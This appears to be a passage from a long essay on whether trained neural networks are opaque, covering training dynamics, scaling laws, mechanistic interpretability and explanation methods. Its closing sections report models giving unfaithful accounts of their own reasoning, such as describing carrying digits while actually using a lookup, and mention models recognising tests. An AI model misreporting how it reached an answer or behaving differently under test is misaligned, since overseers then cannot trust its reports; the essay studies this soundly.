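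An experiment in *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) supports Stein and Raidl better. The researchers made two copies of an image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with no other source of randomness. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies end up far apart. The loss rose and then fell along a straight line from one copy's final weights to the other's, which suggests that the copies had settled in different regions of low loss. Reordering one copy's units to match the other's did not remove the rise, so the copies probably differed in what they computed, not just in how their units were arranged.

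Kwok and colleagues also found that the same changes had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete. The copies did not drift apart exponentially, unlike copies of a textbook chaotic system. Wider networks with fewer layers were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but no setting the researchers tried removed the initial sensitivity.

Feedback arises because the update to each weight depends on the current values of the others. In a network with two weights in a row, y = a·b·x, the slope of the loss with respect to a is (y − target)·b·x. While b is close to zero, a hardly moves. As b grows, a changes faster, and this in turn speeds up b. In natural systems, such loops often prevent scientists from finding a formula for what happens. Stein and Raidl think that machine-learning researchers are in a similar position and have to rely on experiments,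 which are sometimes impossible to reproduce or biased towards the result the researchers hope for. They are right, but the same is true of medicine, and few people would conclude that diseases are beyond human knowledge. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that machine-learning researchers have one large advantage over natural scientists, since the training program is itself a complete and accurate description of the process.

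Their most striking example of sensitivity to data comes from a 2017 experiment by Koh and Liang. Altering one training image, too slightly for anyone to see, changed a classifier's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Nobody could have anticipated this by looking, but Koh and Liang found the alteration by calculating how changes to the image's pixels would affect the predictions. The experiment is therefore also evidence that people can sometimes trace the influence of a single example. Researchers even use the order of the data to influence training. In an early experiment with this method, Bengio and colleagues trained a network on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied shapes. The timing of the switch affected how well the network classified new shapes.

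Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because a learning process without these three features would no longer be the same kind of process. This could mean that the sensitivity will always be there, or that people's ignorance will. Only permanent ignorance would support the in-principle reading, and it doesn't follow from permanent sensitivity. One of Stein and Raidl's own illustrations makes this clear. Take a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

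x → 4x(1 − x)

If x is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x), a start of 0.51 becomes 0.530 after ten steps, while a start of 0.52 becomes 0.996. Yet mathematicians understand this process very well. They have an exact formula for the value after n steps, sin²(2ⁿ·arcsin √x₀), where x₀ is the starting value, and can prove that in the long run, for almost every start, a third of the values fall below 0.25. Long-range prediction fails only when the start isn't known precisely. Meteorologists never know the starting state of the weather that precisely, but engineers can record a network's starting weights exactly.

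### The proposed theory of learning

Simon and thirteen colleagues accept that training is complex but deny that this makes it opaque. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, since anyone with access can record every weight, update and error. They think a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is beginning to emerge. Like the physics of gases, it would mostly describe overall quantities rather than the path of each component. Their evidence includes exactly solvable cases, simplified limits such as infinitely wide networks, empirical laws, methods for predicting good training settings, and patterns that recur in very different networks.

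The network with two weights in a row is one of the solvable cases, despite its feedback. Suppose a and b start out equal and small, the inputs have a typical size of 1, and each step is tiny. Let s be the product a·b, s₀ its starting value and s* the value that fits the data. If t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, then

s(t) = s* / (1 + (s*/s₀ − 1)·e^(−2s*t))

At first s barely changes for a long time, then it rises quickly and levels off at s*. Starting from s₀ = 0.001, s gets halfway to s* = 3 at t = 1.33, but takes until t = 3.45 to get halfway to s* = 1. Saxe and colleagues solved larger networks of this type in 2014 and showed that they learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Feedback therefore doesn't always rule out an exact solution. But these networks have no nonlinear units, so they couldn't compute even what the hand-worked network computes.

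A second result, for realistic networks, concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. For a single weight with loss ½·c·w², where c is the curvature, an update with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηc)·w. This brings w closer to its best value, 0, only if c is less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w changes sign each time but shrinks toward 0. At 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, so it moves further from 0.

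In experiments with three types of image classifier, the sharpness rose until it was close to this limit of 2/η and then stayed there, but training didn't break down. This happened at every learning rate tested. Later work explained that the sharpness stays near the limit because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers it again. The experiments used the whole dataset for each update, which large networks normally don't. Simon and colleagues also say that nobody has a quantitative explanation, for realistic networks, of why the sharpness rises.

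The theory has also replaced some of the guesswork that Stein and Raidl describe. Engineers used to search again for a good learning rate whenever they built a larger network. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists found how to adjust the starting weights and learning rates to the width, so that the best setting for a narrow network is also close to the best for a much wider one. Engineers can now tune a small network, which takes less computation, and transfer the setting to a large one. This seems to be a case of what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the characteristic effects of a choice without exact calculation and to control the outcome.

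In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the weights into its hidden units barely changed during training, although the error fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, those weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three units it was imitating. The general theory predicts this difference.

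The best-known regularities are scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the loss falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. If a tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 15%, the next tenfold increase should lower it by another 15%. But engineers have to measure that percentage, because nobody can yet reliably work it out from the data and the design of the network. Scaling laws are therefore more useful for predicting the loss than for explaining it.

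Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little role in everyday practice and that tracking individual weights in a large network "seems all but hopeless". They expect that understanding large language models will take considerable time. They respond to the complaint that decades of searching have produced no such theory by arguing that the most useful evidence comes from recent networks and that major sciences have usually taken decades too. This reply is reasonable, but it justifies hope more than the confidence of their title.

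### What laws about averages leave out

A physicist can explain the pressure in a tyre without knowing where any molecule is, because two samples of air at the same temperature and density behave alike for almost every purpose. A law about a network's average performance would give people similar knowledge only if networks with the same average performance were alike in the other respects people care about.

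Their averages tend to be close. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of small language models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. The estimates are rough, with five models in each group, but they suggest that the variation is small and that almost any small disturbance produces most of it.

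Individual answers are another matter. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs of language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The ten runs of each size differed only in their starting weights and the order and grouping of their data. Accuracy on standard tests was similar within each size, apart from two runs that had also shown sudden jumps in loss during training. But when the researchers compared the models' answers one by one, the agreement between runs was only moderate. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

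κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The value was about 0.5, which means that on questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, two models choose the same option about 62% of the time. A law that covers both models equally well cannot explain why one chose B and the other chose C.

More accurate models should disagree less, since two models that each answer 95% of the questions correctly must agree on at least 90% of them. But when they do disagree, at least one is wrong, and those are often the answers people most want to explain. Accuracy can also be unstable. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly with the starting weights, even when the order of the data was fixed. The models' success at predicting text was fairly stable, but it was an unreliable guide to what they could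 do.

However, Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different designs that produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If networks often converge like this, a theory might eventually predict what any network will learn from a given kind of data, not just its average error. They caution that nobody knows how general the convergence is, and that the answer depends on how researchers measure similarity.

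People can also study the history of a single run. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, give each training example credit for how much its update reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. In the model with one weight, if x = 1 comes first, the final weight is 0.06. The first update reduces the squared distance from 0.0036 to 0.0016 and the second reduces it to zero, so the examples receive 0.0020 and 0.0016. In the other order, the example with x = 2 receives nothing and the example with x = 1 receives all 0.01. The measure gives each example a definite contribution, but only for a particular run.

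Nishida and colleagues applied the measure to 18 versions of a family of language models with up to 12 billion weights, using 154 saved states from each run. Literary texts had a larger effect in moving the models towards their final weights early in training, while scientific and technical texts had a larger effect later. The pattern broadly held across different starting weights and data orders. The figures for single examples are less certain, because the researchers had to approximate what happened between saved states. In the smallest model, the correlation between approximate and exact credit was 0.95 late in training but only 0.62 in an early stretch. If language models resemble the image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues studied, the method is least accurate near the stage of training when small differences matter most.

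Laws about averages therefore refute the process reading only for some questions. People can often explain why a run failed to learn, or why its sharpness stopped rising. For a large network, they usually can't explain why training led to its particular weights, or why networks from two runs answer the same question differently. This gives little support to the in-principle reading. Engineers can record a run's history or replay it, and nobody has shown that the important features of that history can't be described more briefly. Even if they couldn't, the argument from identical networks would still apply, and someone might learn how the finished network works without knowing how it came to work that way.

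## Whether the hidden layers of a trained network can be read

A researcher who receives a trained network without any record of its training still has every weight, and can run the network on any input and observe what each unit does. On the in-principle reading, people could never turn this information into knowledge of how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to gain this knowledge by looking for the internal mechanisms that produce a trained network's behaviour.

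### Why one unit rarely stands for one thing

In the hand-worked network, h1 is positive when the first input is on and the second is off. Most units in a language model don't have a single meaning like this. They are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units and so can't have a separate unit for each.

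Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer passes on only two numbers, but later layers need to know whether a text mentions a river, a violin or a tax. Each topic can have its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

river = (1, 0)

violin = (−0.5, 0.87)

tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text that mentions only a violin produces the pair (−0.5, 0.87). A later unit can test for violins by multiplying each number by the matching number in the violin pair and adding the products, which gives 1. The corresponding tests for rivers and taxes each give −0.5, which max(0, …) turns into zero. The later units therefore get all three answers right, although neither number stands for a single topic. The first number, for example, is positive for rivers and negative for both violins and taxes.

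If a text mentions both a river and a violin, the two pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each topic scores only 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if the topics rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in most texts.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) explains that researchers call such a direction a feature if it corresponds to a property people can interpret. Anyone who knows the three directions can read this layer easily, but someone who has only the weights must find the directions first.

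### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers usually look for features by training a second network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method developed at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. The second network learns to reproduce the outputs of the original network's layers while keeping nearly all its own units at zero. Roughly, its training minimises

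(reconstruction error)² + λ · (penalty for active units)

where λ determines how much the penalty counts. In the example with three topics, the second network could have one unit for each direction, so a text about a violin would activate a single unit. Researchers then examine the texts that activate each unit and give it a label, such as "violin".

To explain a network's behaviour, researchers need to know how its features affect each other as well as what the features are. A set of features and the weights that connect them is called a circuit. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes one that Chris Olah and colleagues found in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of the classifier's units respond to curves. The researchers traced these units' connections back to the input and found that early units detect simple edges, later ones combine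 these into lines, and others combine lines into curves. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

The units might have responded to particular curved objects instead of curves in general, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves in different colours. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand according to the description. It responded to pictures in much the same way as the original.

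A more common test is an intervention, in which researchers change something inside a network and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Fixing h1 at zero makes the output wrong for (1, 0) and leaves the other three rows of the table unchanged, as we would expect if h1 detects that only the first input is on.

Finding information in a hidden layer is weaker evidence, because the rest of the network may not use it. In the hand-worked network, for example, whether h1 or h2 is positive also shows which of the two inputs is on. But the output is 1 in both cases, so this information doesn't affect it.

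### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success concerns modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic in which 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, use attention layers to move information between positions in the input. This one had one attention layer, followed by a layer of 512 units, and more than 200,000 weights in total.

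The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. It had evidently learned more than a list of answers, although no one had programmed it with a method for adding.

By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network used the following method:

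1. It places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents this position by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the two positions to get the position of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

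For 100 + 20 with a frequency of 1, the number 100 lies 100/113 of the way round the circle and 20 lies 20/113. Adding the angles gives one full turn plus 7/113 of a turn. This is the position of 7, which is the right answer because 120 − 113 = 7.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the next best, which scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

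Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five scores explains 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with short formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. The remaining 79 units fitted such formulas less well, so the account is incomplete in some details.

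The account also helped explain the network's training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network gradually developed the circle method while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only later, once a rule that favours small weights had removed most of what the network had memorised.

If this network was algorithmically opaque, the result refutes the in-principle reading. A defender of that reading could say the network was never opaque, since a person could do all the multiplications for one pair of numbers in a few days. But doing so would probably not have revealed the circles, and repeating it for every pair would take about a century. Until someone worked out the method, experts with full access could not say why the network gave its answers, which is what people usually mean when they call a larger network opaque.

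A better reply is that modular addition is unusually easy to study, because mathematicians already understood it and every question has one right answer. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. The result refutes a claim about all opaque networks, but these limits make it weak evidence about language models.

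### Different accounts of the same task

Later research found that networks don't all add in the same way. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two methods, called the clock and the pizza. Clock networks add the two angles, as described above. Pizza networks add the two positions on the circle as if they were arrows, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them.

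McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the right answer belongs to all the groups. If they are right, the clock and the pizza do not conflict.

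Modular multiplication seemed much harder to interpret. Researchers found that networks trained on it used all the frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a more complicated method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the complexity came from the way people had analysed the networks. The trick is to list the numbers in a different order. With 7 as the modulus, the powers of 3 are:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
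|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the number with exponent 5 in the table. That number is also 5, which is correct because 12 − 7 = 5. When researchers analysed the networks in terms of these exponents, which turn multiplication into addition, they again found a few clear frequencies.

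This is a good reason not to conclude from a failed analysis that nobody could ever understand a network. But researchers succeeded here because mathematicians had already worked out how multiplication relates to addition. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to write a sonnet or recognise a friend's face.

### Tracing a language model's answers

Lindsey and colleagues applied Anthropic's method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company released in October 2024. In one test, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have produced this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or simply by using a learned association between Dallas and Austin.

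The researchers found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals together activated others that made "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

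In another test, the model wrote a second line for a poem whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended with "rabbit". Changing these features changed the ending. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write that their findings cover only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

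The method has several limitations. Researchers trace the steps in a replacement model, which uses up to 30 million features to imitate parts of the original. In tests on a smaller language model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only half the cases. To study a particular prompt, researchers add corrections that make the two models agree exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The method also doesn't explain why attention layers move information from one word rather than another. A trace can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections after researchers remove the less important ones.

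These results count against the process reading for some narrow questions, such as why the model answered "Austin", but that reading still seems right for most questions about large language models. The results are weaker evidence about the in-principle reading, because a method that fails on three-quarters of prompts may only need improvement. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a free tool that lets other researchers use similar methods. Its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

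### Networks with fewer connections

Engineers can also try to train networks that are easier to read, by making most weights zero so that each unit has only a few connections to trace. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). One task was to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers could follow the few units that identified the opening mark and copied its type to the end.

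Gao and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, those with more weights set to zero had simpler circuits but were less capable. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable once a model had more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their results suggest that some of the opacity of ordinary networks comes from how people train them and isn't necessary for the task. It is uncertain whether a highly capable model could be this readable.

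### How an account of a network can be wrong

By late 2026, researchers could find features and circuits more easily than they could establish what they did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to one in neuroscience. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The region matters to singing, but the immediate disruption doesn't show that the region produces the song, because silencing it also disturbs other regions.

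Interventions on networks have the same weakness. A radio goes silent if someone removes its fuse, but the fuse doesn't decode the signal. Hu and colleagues also point out that after researchers disable part of a language model's attention layer, later parts can partly compensate, so the disabled part looks less important than it was. They propose stating what a component is supposed to do and deriving detailed predictions from that, including what should stay the same. The experiment that replaced Texas with California is convincing because the hypothesis predicted a particular new answer, not just a worse one.

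An explanation that correctly predicts every output of a network may still misdescribe the steps in between. The formula (x1 − x2)² gives the same four results as the hand-worked network, but the network never squares anything. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore require an explanation to match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

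Another difficulty is that features are not unique. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the networks researchers train to find features may split one concept into several features, produce duplicates, or find different features when retrained from a different random start. If two runs give different features, it is hard to maintain that both have found the real building blocks of the network being studied.

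This gives the in-principle reading some support, but not much. Two different descriptions of a network may both be correct, just as a city can be described by street addresses or by latitude and longitude. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can change between runs while the larger spaces they span stay much the same. The stable facts about a network may therefore lie at a more general level than single features, as McCracken and colleagues found for addition. The more immediate danger, which Barez and colleagues also discuss, is that a partial or mistaken account will give people false confidence in a model.

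### Whether networks contain concepts people cannot grasp

A more serious obstacle would be a network that used concepts no human could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and distinguish them from unfamiliar concepts, which people could learn with effort and good explanations. If much of a network's behavior depended on alien concepts, better methods for finding features would not help, because nobody would understand the features they found.

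Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form claims that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time, tools and good explanations. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. They describe the principle as a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true. They also leave others to define which kinds of intelligence are suitable, and a narrow enough definition would make the principle trivial.

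An assumption is no more likely to be true because a research field depends on it. Astrology, for example, depends on the assumption that the planets influence people's lives. But critics of the entailment claim don't need the principle, because a single opaque network that people understand would refute the claim, even if other networks are full of alien concepts.

Kästner and Crook give some reasons for optimism. They answer the objection that large models have too many weights by pointing out that researchers look for patterns, each of which may involve many weights and occur many times. They accept that people may lack the concepts to describe some of these patterns, but note that scientists have often had to invent concepts for unfamiliar things. Although neuroscientists still don't understand the brain as a whole, researchers can measure everything in an artificial network and repeat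 any experiment exactly.

These are good reasons to keep trying, but Kästner and Crook want more than explanations of single circuits. They argue that people need to know how a network works as a whole to predict what it will do in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When researchers stuck a paper label naming another object on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as that object. Researchers later found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake.

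The example shows how knowledge of a few units can explain a surprising error. It doesn't show that anyone understood CLIP as a whole, and the work on InceptionV1 covered only its first five layers. People may be able to explain many parts of a large model but not how they all work together. That would probably refute the process reading for many particular questions, but it would fall short of what Kästner and Crook hope for.

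### Whether internal findings need evidence from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more sceptical about looking inside a network. They think methods based on features or circuits are too fragile to show whether a language model has something like beliefs, desires or intentions. They want researchers to combine these methods with severe tests of how models behave in many different contexts.

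Suppose researchers find a feature that is active when a language model gives false answers, and label it "intention to deceive". The feature might instead respond to fiction, to uncertainty, or to the kind of question people ask when they test for deception. Researchers could only find out by observing when the feature is active and what the model does when they change it. Friedman and Duede therefore seem right that the label needs support from behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues likewise regard the effects of interventions on the model's output as the most important check on their own work.

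None of this favours the in-principle reading, because people can observe behaviour as well as weights. Internal evidence is still needed, for example when a model can recognise a test. Researchers can then look for a feature that is active only during tests, suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Quan Cheng offers an argument that no one will ever fully explain a large language model. In the 1980s, programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis". These systems worked in some narrow fields but never came close to what language models can do. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, builds a proof by contradiction on this history:

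1. Assume that people can fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

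Step 2 depends on what "human-readable" means. A language model's weights, together with instructions for multiplying and adding them, form a set of rules that completely describes the model's behaviour, and a person can read any one rule. If that makes the rules human-readable, there is no contradiction, because this set of rules is exactly as capable as the model. Cheng must therefore mean rules that people can understand as a whole.

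The main problem is that "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it covers every possible set of readable rules. The history behind step 4 concerns only the sets that people managed to write down after interviewing experts. That history shows that interviewing experts was a poor way to find good rules, but not that no good rules existed. People might be able to extract rules from a trained model that no expert could have stated in an interview.

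The network that learned modular addition illustrates the mistake. A simple rule, "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113", describes its behaviour and is no weaker than the network. Similarly, a researcher who had studied the trained curve detector could set the weights of a working copy by hand. Neither network is a language model, but Cheng's argument depends on some reason why rules that describe a system must be weaker than the system, and these examples show that no such reason applies to all systems.

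Cheng also draws a stronger conclusion than the argument would support even if every step were true. If no set of readable rules covers everything a model can do, it doesn't follow that the rules leave out exactly the valuable part. The step from Dallas to Texas, for example, is useful, and researchers have explained a good deal of it.

Cheng then argues that AI can't help. He cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model can't fully explain itself. But the theorem is about which statements of arithmetic a formal system can prove, and doesn't prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself. Programmers have long written short programs that print their own code, for example. Cheng adds that if a larger model explained a smaller one, people would then need an explanation of the larger one. But they might not need one, because they could test the proposed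 explanation by intervening on the smaller model, just as they can check the factors of 8,051 without knowing how a computer found them.

He also argues that human concepts are discrete while a network's processes are continuous, so any description of those processes loses something. The same reasoning would make a pendulum opaque, because it also moves continuously, yet physicists understand it well. Networks are also not strictly continuous, because computers store their weights with a limited number of digits.

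A better argument, close to Cheng's, uses the theorem he cites that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. If a network's behaviour has no short description, then no short explanation of it can always be right. The behaviour of large language models may well have no short description, because they have learned an enormous number of separate facts.

But people can understand something they can't summarise. A telephone directory for a large city has no short version that gives every number correctly, and nobody could memorise it. Yet anyone can understand how it works, because it lists names in alphabetical order, each with a number. Cheng accepts that researchers can usefully explain parts of a model. If the rest of a large language model is mostly a vast store of facts with an intelligible way of finding and combining them, people could know everything that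 matters about its workings without knowing every entry. It is still an open question whether the rest is like this, and neither Cheng's argument nor the Principle of Explanatory Optimism can answer it in advance.

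## Whether a single output can be explained

A patient whose mole a network has labelled cancerous may want to know why it gave this label for this photograph, rather than how the network works in general. A doctor who had made the diagnosis could point to the mole's ragged edge, say that the mole looks like earlier ones that turned out to be cancerous, or say that a smoother edge would have changed his mind. Researchers have methods for getting each kind of answer from a network. It is difficult to ensure that the answers are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the output and aren't merely plausible.

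### Which parts of the input mattered

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. A popular method adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing a team's winnings among its members:

1. Choose a comparison input.
2. Change its parts to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each change moves the output.
3. Do this for every possible order of changes, and average the results for each part.

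The hand-worked network outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). How much credit each part gets depends on the comparison:

| Comparison input | Its output | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these rows correctly answers a different question, such as why the output was 1 when (0, 0) would have given 0. An engineer could avoid choosing among them by averaging over all four possible inputs, which gives each part of the input a credit of 0.25. But the parts of (0, 1) get the same credits, so the averages don't show that the output depends only on whether the two inputs differ.

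A photograph has too many pixels for a program to try every order. Programs therefore sample some orders, or use a quicker measure such as the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, and display the result as a heat map. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned. A faithful map should then change a great deal, but the maps from some methods hardly changed, which suggests that they mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture. Failing this test is good evidence that a map is unfaithful, though an unfaithful map can still pass.

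### Which training examples mattered

An influence estimate describes how an output would have differed without a particular training example. Engineers could measure this effect by removing the example and retraining the model, but doing so for every example would take far too much computation, so they usually estimate it.

Take the model y = w·x again, with a target of 1 for x = 1 and a target of 0 for x = 2. The weight with the smallest total loss is 0.2. To estimate the effect of removing the example with x = 2:

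1. Find the slope of that example's loss at the final weight, which is (2·0.2 − 0)·2 = 0.8.
2. Find the curvature of the total loss, which is 1² + 2² = 5.
3. Divide the slope by the curvature and add the result to the weight, which gives 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36.

The correct answer is w = 1, which fits the remaining example perfectly. The estimate is poor because it assumes a small change, and removing half the data is a large one. If the data contained 100 copies of each example, the estimated weight after removing one copy of x = 2 would be 0.2016, which matches the exact value to four decimal places.

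Large networks have plenty of data, but their loss doesn't have the simple bowl shape that makes this calculation work. Barez and colleagues list alternatives in their survey, including retraining on parts of the data and following the path of training. Søgaard considers influence estimates generally unreliable and hard to evaluate. He points out that two networks with different starting weights respond to different examples, even if they see the same data in the same order.

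Retraining is an imperfect check for a similar reason. Two training runs of a language model on the same data often produce different answers to a question, so if an answer changes after one example is removed, the removal may not be the cause. Still, a patient is asking about the network that labelled her mole, so it doesn't matter to her that another run would have learned from other photographs. The estimates can be informative about a single network. Koh and Liang, for example, used them to find invisible changes to a training image that would alter a classifier's predictions.

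### What change would have altered the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. To find one, a program needs a target output and a way to measure the size of a change. It then searches for the smallest change that produces the target output.

Suppose the inputs of the hand-worked network can take any value between 0 and 1, and a bank refuses a loan when the output is 0.5 or more. For an applicant with inputs (0.9, 0.1), the output is 0.8. The bank would have approved the loan if x1 had been just under 0.6, if x2 had been just over 0.4, or if x1 had been just under 0.75 and x2 just over 0.25. The total change is the same size in each case, so the choice among them should depend on what the applicant wants to know. If she can't alter x1, only the change to x2 alone is useful to her as advice.

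Counterfactual explanations have a major advantage over heat maps, because anyone with access to the network can check one by running the changed input. A correct one also provides a little of what Beisbart requires for understanding why a result occurred, which is being able to say how it would differ in other circumstances. But a correct explanation of an image classifier's output can still be useless, because the smallest change is often a faint pattern of altered pixels that nobody can see. A program can avoid this by searching only among realistic pictures, but someone then has to decide which pictures are realistic.

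People can also read too much into a counterfactual. If a smoother edge would have changed this label, it doesn't follow that the network always responds to edges, or that it would respond to them for a mole on darker skin.

### Explanations that language models give of themselves

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences. Many current models also write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps usually improve the answers and look like a record of how the model reached them.

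A model's explanation of its own output can be inaccurate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) discusses a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Circuit tracing showed that the model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The answer was correct, but the explanation left out the lookup table.

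Barez and colleagues propose that faithful reasoning has to meet four conditions:

- The steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would affect the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated steps and not on some unstated motive.
- The steps include every critical cause of the answer.
- The steps follow the standards of good reasoning.

The last condition is doubtful, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by saying that the condition is not a strict requirement. The other three are reasonable and don't require a model to report every multiplication.

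These faults matter because people rely on such reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the reasoning accurately describing what the model did. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

### Planting a hint

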